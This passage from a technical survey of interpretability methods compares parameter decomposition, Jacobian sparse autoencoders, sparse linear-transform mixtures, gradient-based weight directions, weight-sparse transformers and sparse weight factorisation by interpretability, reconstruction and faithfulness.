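| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2b | Qwen-3-8b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues' method | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
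| Adversarial method | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Adversarial method, importance above 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.26 |

On GPT-2 small, the adversarial method does as well as the transcoder once low importances are ignored, much as it did in the original study. On the two larger models, it stays close to chance. Its components also overlap heavily in Gemma, where two are active on many of the same tokens.

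Size is only one possible reason. Cao and colleagues decomposed one matrix at a time, and removing part of a single matrix from a large model may hardly change the output, which leaves the adversarial method little to learn from. The method is also sensitive to its settings. The researchers used the same sparsity coefficient for all three models, one-twentieth of the value in the original study, although Bushnaq and colleagues advise tuning it for each model. Adjusting the sparsity penalty automatically did not help, so poor tuning of that setting is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

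When Cao and colleagues also trained the adversarial method on the matrix's own output and ignored importances below 0.1, its score rose to 0.38 on Gemma and 0.34 on Qwen. Both scores were still well below those of their own method, so the matrix's distance from the final output explains only part of the problem.

They also came close to testing the ablation criterion by itself. When they trained a transcoder to tolerate random ablations, with the same data and the same number of active latents, its score fell from 0.54 to 0.18 on GPT-2 small and from 0.60 to 0.22 on Qwen. The drop may be due more to the transcoder than to the criterion. An inactive latent is not a piece of the original weights, so there is no reason to expect the output to stay the same when it is switched on.

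In the opposite test, which is fairer to the criterion, Cao and colleagues removed the ablation losses from the version of the adversarial method that also trains on the matrix's own output. The interpretability score fell from 0.43 to 0.28 on GPT-2 small but rose slightly on Gemma, from 0.25 to 0.30, and on Qwen, from 0.24 to 0.27. Requiring unneeded components to be removable therefore made the components easier to interpret only in the smallest of the three models, where the method already worked reasonably well.

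## Other ways to make computation sparse

Besides counting the components that an input needs, researchers have tried to make computation sparse by limiting the connections between latents, the number of small linear maps in use, the number of weight directions that affect an output, or the number of weights in the network. Most of these methods don't require the parts to sum to an existing network, and they differ in how they treat dense features.

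### Fewer connections between latents

Suppose we train one sparse autoencoder on an MLP's input and another on its output. Both can have few active latents even if every active input latent affects every active output latent, which would make the computation between them hard to follow. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (Farnik, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains the two autoencoders together and penalises the connections between them.

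They measure a connection by the derivative $J_{ij}$, which tells us how much output latent $i$ changes when input latent $j$ changes slightly. The table of all these derivatives is called the Jacobian. If $x$ and $y$ are the MLP's input and output, and $\hat{x}$ and $\hat{y}$ are their reconstructions, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{MSE}(x,\hat{x}) + \mathrm{MSE}(y,\hat{y}) + \frac{\lambda}{k^2}\sum_{i,j}|J_{ij}|,$$

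where MSE is the mean squared error and $k$ is the number of active latents in each autoencoder. The last term favours a few strong connections over many weak ones. For example, if an input latent's effect has length 1 and is spread evenly over 32 output latents, each derivative is about 0.18 and they add up to 5.7. If the whole effect falls on one output latent, the sum is 1.

Two dictionaries of 32,000 latents each have about a billion possible connections, but with $k = 32$ only the 1,024 between active latents matter for any token. The penalty therefore takes little compute. On the smallest model, training a pair of autoencoders took 72 minutes, compared with 33 minutes for one ordinary autoencoder.

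In the language model Pythia-410m, the penalty greatly reduced the number of large derivatives. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, and the latents stayed about as interpretable. The connections were much sparser in trained models than in copies with random weights, which suggests that the method detects structure the models learned.

A derivative only describes small changes, so Farnik and colleagues also tested a large one. They subtracted 1 from input latents, whose median value was 2.5. The derivative predicted the change in the output latent almost exactly for 97.7% of input-output pairs. This changes only one latent at a time, so it is a weaker test than ablating parts in arbitrary combinations.

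The method can represent a dense feature that few mechanisms use. A latent for position would take up one of the 32 places on every token, but it would add to the connection penalty only where it affected an active output latent. However, sparse connections don't imply sparse mechanisms. If the MLP applied a single rotation, the output dictionary could be a rotated copy of the input dictionary. Each latent would then connect mainly to its rotated copy, even though the network used the whole rotation on every input.

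The method does not require anything to sum to the original weights, and its autoencoders only approximate the activations on either side of the MLP. The MLP itself is unchanged, whereas a transcoder replaces it. Farnik and colleagues list several limits: the method handles one MLP at a time, they built it for an older type of MLP, and its top-k function can encourage latents that are active very often.

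The size of a connection can also be a misleading measure of its usefulness. A 2026 note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread examined virtual weights, the effective connections between parts in different layers. Removing the least effective 70% raised a model's loss by only 0.01, but both helpful and harmful connections occurred at every size. Farnik and colleagues avoid part of this problem by measuring connections on real inputs, but their penalty still depends on size rather than usefulness.

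### Linear maps that switch on and off

Transcoders need many latents to describe arithmetic, as they do for rotations. Researchers at Anthropic found transcoder latents for individual sums, such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, but other research suggests that models handle many sums with one geometric transformation.

In July 2025, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, proposed replacing the latents with low-rank linear maps:

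$$f(x) = \sum_t \phi(e_t \cdot x - b_t)\; U_tV_t\,x.$$

The gate $\phi(e_t \cdot x - b_t)$ determines whether transform $t$ is on and how strongly. The matrix $U_tV_t$ acts on the whole activation vector. Training makes $f(x)$ match the MLP's output and penalises the product of each gate's value and its transform's Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the matrix's squared entries).

This method minimises the number of active transforms, and a transform of rank 512 counts as one. The norm penalises large transforms more, but the penalty grows slowly. If all the singular values are equal, the penalty for a transform of rank 512 is about 23 times that for a transform of rank one, whereas the total rank, which Braun and colleagues penalise, would be 512 times as high.

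The penalty can therefore favour merging transforms that are often on together. Suppose two rank-one transforms have the same norm, read perpendicular directions, and are on equally often and at the same strength. The merged transform has $\sqrt{2}$ times the norm of either one. If merging doesn't harm the output, it lowers the penalty when each transform is on for more than about 59% of the inputs that use the other, compared with 62% in the earlier description-length example.

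Lindsey and colleagues trained transforms on the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Mixing ranks from 32 to 512 worked better than giving every transform the same rank. With the same number of parameters and L0, the transforms had much lower reconstruction error than transcoders. Even the smallest set of transforms did better than transcoders that had about 10 million latents and were trained with 1,024 times as much compute.

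Comparing transforms with transcoders at the same L0 favours the transforms, because one active transform can use hundreds of directions. A second test, on an 18-layer model, favours them for the same reason. The transforms matched the original MLP's response to small input changes better than transcoders did, but a transcoder with 50 active latents can respond in at most 50 independent directions, many fewer than 50 transforms can. These results are good evidence that linear maps describe an MLP efficiently, though they don't show that the MLP uses the same maps.

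These transforms can easily represent dense features because the gate and the map can read different directions. A gate could respond to a rare switch while its map carried the position, so the transform would be on only when the switch was. An always-on gate could represent a rotation that the network needs on every input. In practice, higher-rank transforms tended to be on more often. One of these responded to full stops and another to Spanish text.

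The transforms don't have to add up to the original weights, and Bushnaq and colleagues raise the same objection to them as to transcoders.

Lindsey and colleagues call their work preliminary. They could usually tell when a transform was on, but had more trouble telling what it did. They looked up which features each transform connected most strongly, but the results were hard to interpret, probably because of interference. Tracing individual prompts worked better, but some transforms simply responded to common words such as "is". Another, for France, mapped a France feature to a Paris feature, which added little to what the features already showed. The method also needs a separate set of sparse autoencoders to supply the features.

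### Weight directions from gradients

Researchers can use gradients to look for mechanisms in the weights without ablating anything. In 2023, Michaud and others grouped a language model's predictions by the similarity of their gradients, hoping that each group would correspond to a "quantum", or discrete skill. Their method puts each prediction in only one group, although a prediction may depend on several mechanisms.

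Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, allow several mechanisms per prediction. For each input $x$, they pick another input at random and use its output $y_r$ as a reference. They then calculate

$$g = \nabla_W D\big(f(x, W),\, y_r\big),$$

where $D$ measures how far apart the two outputs are. The gradient $g$ describes how small changes to the weights would move the output towards or away from the reference.

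The rest works like a sparse autoencoder for gradients. One matrix turns $g$ into scores, one for each learned direction in weight space. The method keeps the largest 10% of the scores in a batch, and a second matrix uses them to rebuild $g$. Training minimises the reconstruction error relative to the length of $g$. Each direction must also have low rank. Sparsity here means that a few weight directions are enough to explain how sensitive an output is to the weights.

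| Network | Directions allowed | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| Toy model with five features in two dimensions | 5 | 19% |
| Toy model that computes weighted sums of ten inputs | 10 | 6.4% |
| Toy model that squares five inputs | 5 | 32% |
| One attention block of an 8-million-parameter language model | 100 | 40% |
| One block of an image classifier | 100 | 23% |

In all three toy models, each direction corresponded to one input. Another model had 30 inputs in six groups, and the inputs in each group were always active together. There, the method used six of the eight directions allowed, one per group. The squaring network's high error probably came from the 10% setting, which with five directions allows an average of only half a direction per input.

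In the language model, one direction mattered most for predicting "a" after "Once upon", and another for predicting "you" after "Thank". Chrisman and colleagues found most of the directions interpretable but did not test this formally. In the image classifier, 40% of the directions were never used. The researchers describe both experiments on real models as mainly qualitative, with little tuning.

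The method can ignore a dense feature when no mechanism uses it. For example, in the earlier gate $\mathrm{ReLU}(p + s - 1)$, the weight on the position $p$ has zero gradient when the switch $s$ is off. But like gradient attributions, the method can miss attention mechanisms when the softmax is saturated.

The method's directions don't have to sum to the weights. Each has length 1 and an arbitrary sign, so it doesn't show how much of a mechanism the network contains, or whether it contains the mechanism at all. For example, take a network that computes $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ with $w_2 = 0$. The network ignores $x_2$, but changing $w_2$ would still change the output, so the gradient can point to a mechanism the network doesn't have. Braun and colleagues' attributions avoid this by multiplying the gradient by the component's own weights.

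Chrisman and colleagues consider their method's reliance on local gradients a basic limitation. When they moved the squaring network's weights far enough along one direction, the change began to affect other inputs, although much less than the intended one. They also leave open how to treat a "scaffolding" circuit that matters for every output, since they look for directions that matter a lot for some inputs and little for others.

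### Networks with few weights

A network whose weights are mostly zero should need less decomposing. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained such models at OpenAI on Python code. They used the ordinary next-token prediction loss, but after every update they set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. The share they kept usually fell gradually over the first half of training, to about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They also limited activations, though less strictly, keeping about one in four at each point where they applied the limit.

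To measure interpretability, they wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of neurons and channels (individual entries of an activation vector) that could do the task with all others fixed at their average values. The resulting circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in a dense model with the same pretraining loss.

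The circuit for closing strings has only nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double quotation marks. An attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string. The main parts of this circuit also have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so even here most of their connections belong to other computations.

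A circuit for nested lists averages a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text, so a longer list should dilute the signal. The researchers could test this prediction, and both the full model and dense models of similar ability did make more mistakes on long lists.

Weight sparsity limits how many connections a network has, not how many it uses on a given input. It therefore suits a dense feature that only a few parts of the network read. For example, Gao and colleagues found attention channels whose values grow steadily through a text and help the model attend to recent tokens. Such a channel is active almost everywhere but can have very few connections. However, the training does not favour circuits that are rarely active. The researchers suggest also making activity sparse with a mixture of experts, which runs only some parts of the network on each token.

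A network trained this way doesn't need to be split into parts that sum to its original weights, because its weights are already the parts. But the method explains a new model rather than an existing one. Gao and colleagues therefore trained some sparse models together with "bridges", which translate between the sparse model's activations and those of a dense model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a string with the wrong mark. The effect was weaker in a second example. The bridges match only activations and outputs, so the two models could still use different mechanisms.

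The main drawback is the amount of compute required, which Gao and colleagues estimate at 100 to 1,000 times that of dense models of similar ability. They also could not keep sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026), a survey, still lists both problems. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) uses a larger network of about 416 million parameters, but its sparsest version sets only 90% of the weights to zero, leaving about 42 million nonzero.

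The extracted circuits may also misrepresent the sparse models, because fixing everything outside a circuit at its average is only one check. In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (February 2026), Drori reproduced the main results but presented evidence that the circuits differ from the models' actual computations. Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged that their circuits would not fully pass stricter tests.

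Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied one MLP weight at a time instead of extracting circuits. They removed a weight, found the tokens where the predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short program describing those tokens. They then restored the weight only where the program predicted it would matter. A description counted as good if this recovered at least 75% of the lost accuracy and restoring the weight everywhere else recovered at most 25%.

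On new text, 15% of the nonzero weights sampled from a model by Gao and colleagues reliably passed. The figure was 9.6% for a second sparse model, 1.5% for a dense model with the same architecture as the second, and 0.4% for Pythia-70m. Sparse training therefore made individual weights much easier to interpret, but most of the sparse models' nonzero weights still had no adequate description.

### Sparse factors for an existing model

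Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, looked for sparse connections in models that others had already trained. They approximate a weight matrix $W$ by the product of two matrices, $A$ and $B$, that are mostly zero:

$$\min_{A,B}\ \mathbb{E}\,\|hW - hAB\|^2 \quad\text{with at most } K \text{ nonzero entries in } A \text{ and } B,$$

where $h$ is a vector of activations entering the matrix. Each column of $A$ and the matching row of $B$ form a rank-one piece that reads from few places and writes to few places. The method doesn't limit how many pieces are active on an input, so a piece that carries a dense feature costs no more than any other.

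In models of up to 27 billion parameters, replacing one MLP matrix with these pieces gave circuits with fewer connections than transcoders of similar accuracy did, and took less than 1% of the data that transcoders needed. Counting connections favours this method, because it optimises for few connections per piece. The researchers also tried the adversarial method of Bushnaq and colleagues on a single matrix, but with its usual loss on the model's output, it was not accurate enough to compare circuits. This fits the poor results Cao and colleagues had on large models.

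Yan and colleagues then replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small. The errors accumulated, and the model's loss was 3.90. Adjusting the nonzero entries to predict the next token lowered the loss to 3.44, about the same as the 3.45 of a network trained from the start with the same number of nonzero weights. Yan and colleagues used 20.6 million tokens, while the other network was trained on 2.9 billion.

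The pieces sum only roughly to the original weights. When the researchers kept a quarter as many nonzero entries as one GPT-2 matrix has, the sum differed from the original by about 42% of the matrix's size, or 37% when they fitted the weights directly without using activations. The later adjustment isn't designed to reduce this difference, because it trains the pieces to predict text rather than reproduce the original model. The researchers also found that pieces often interact through the MLP's nonlinearity, and they caution against treating each one as an independent mechanism.
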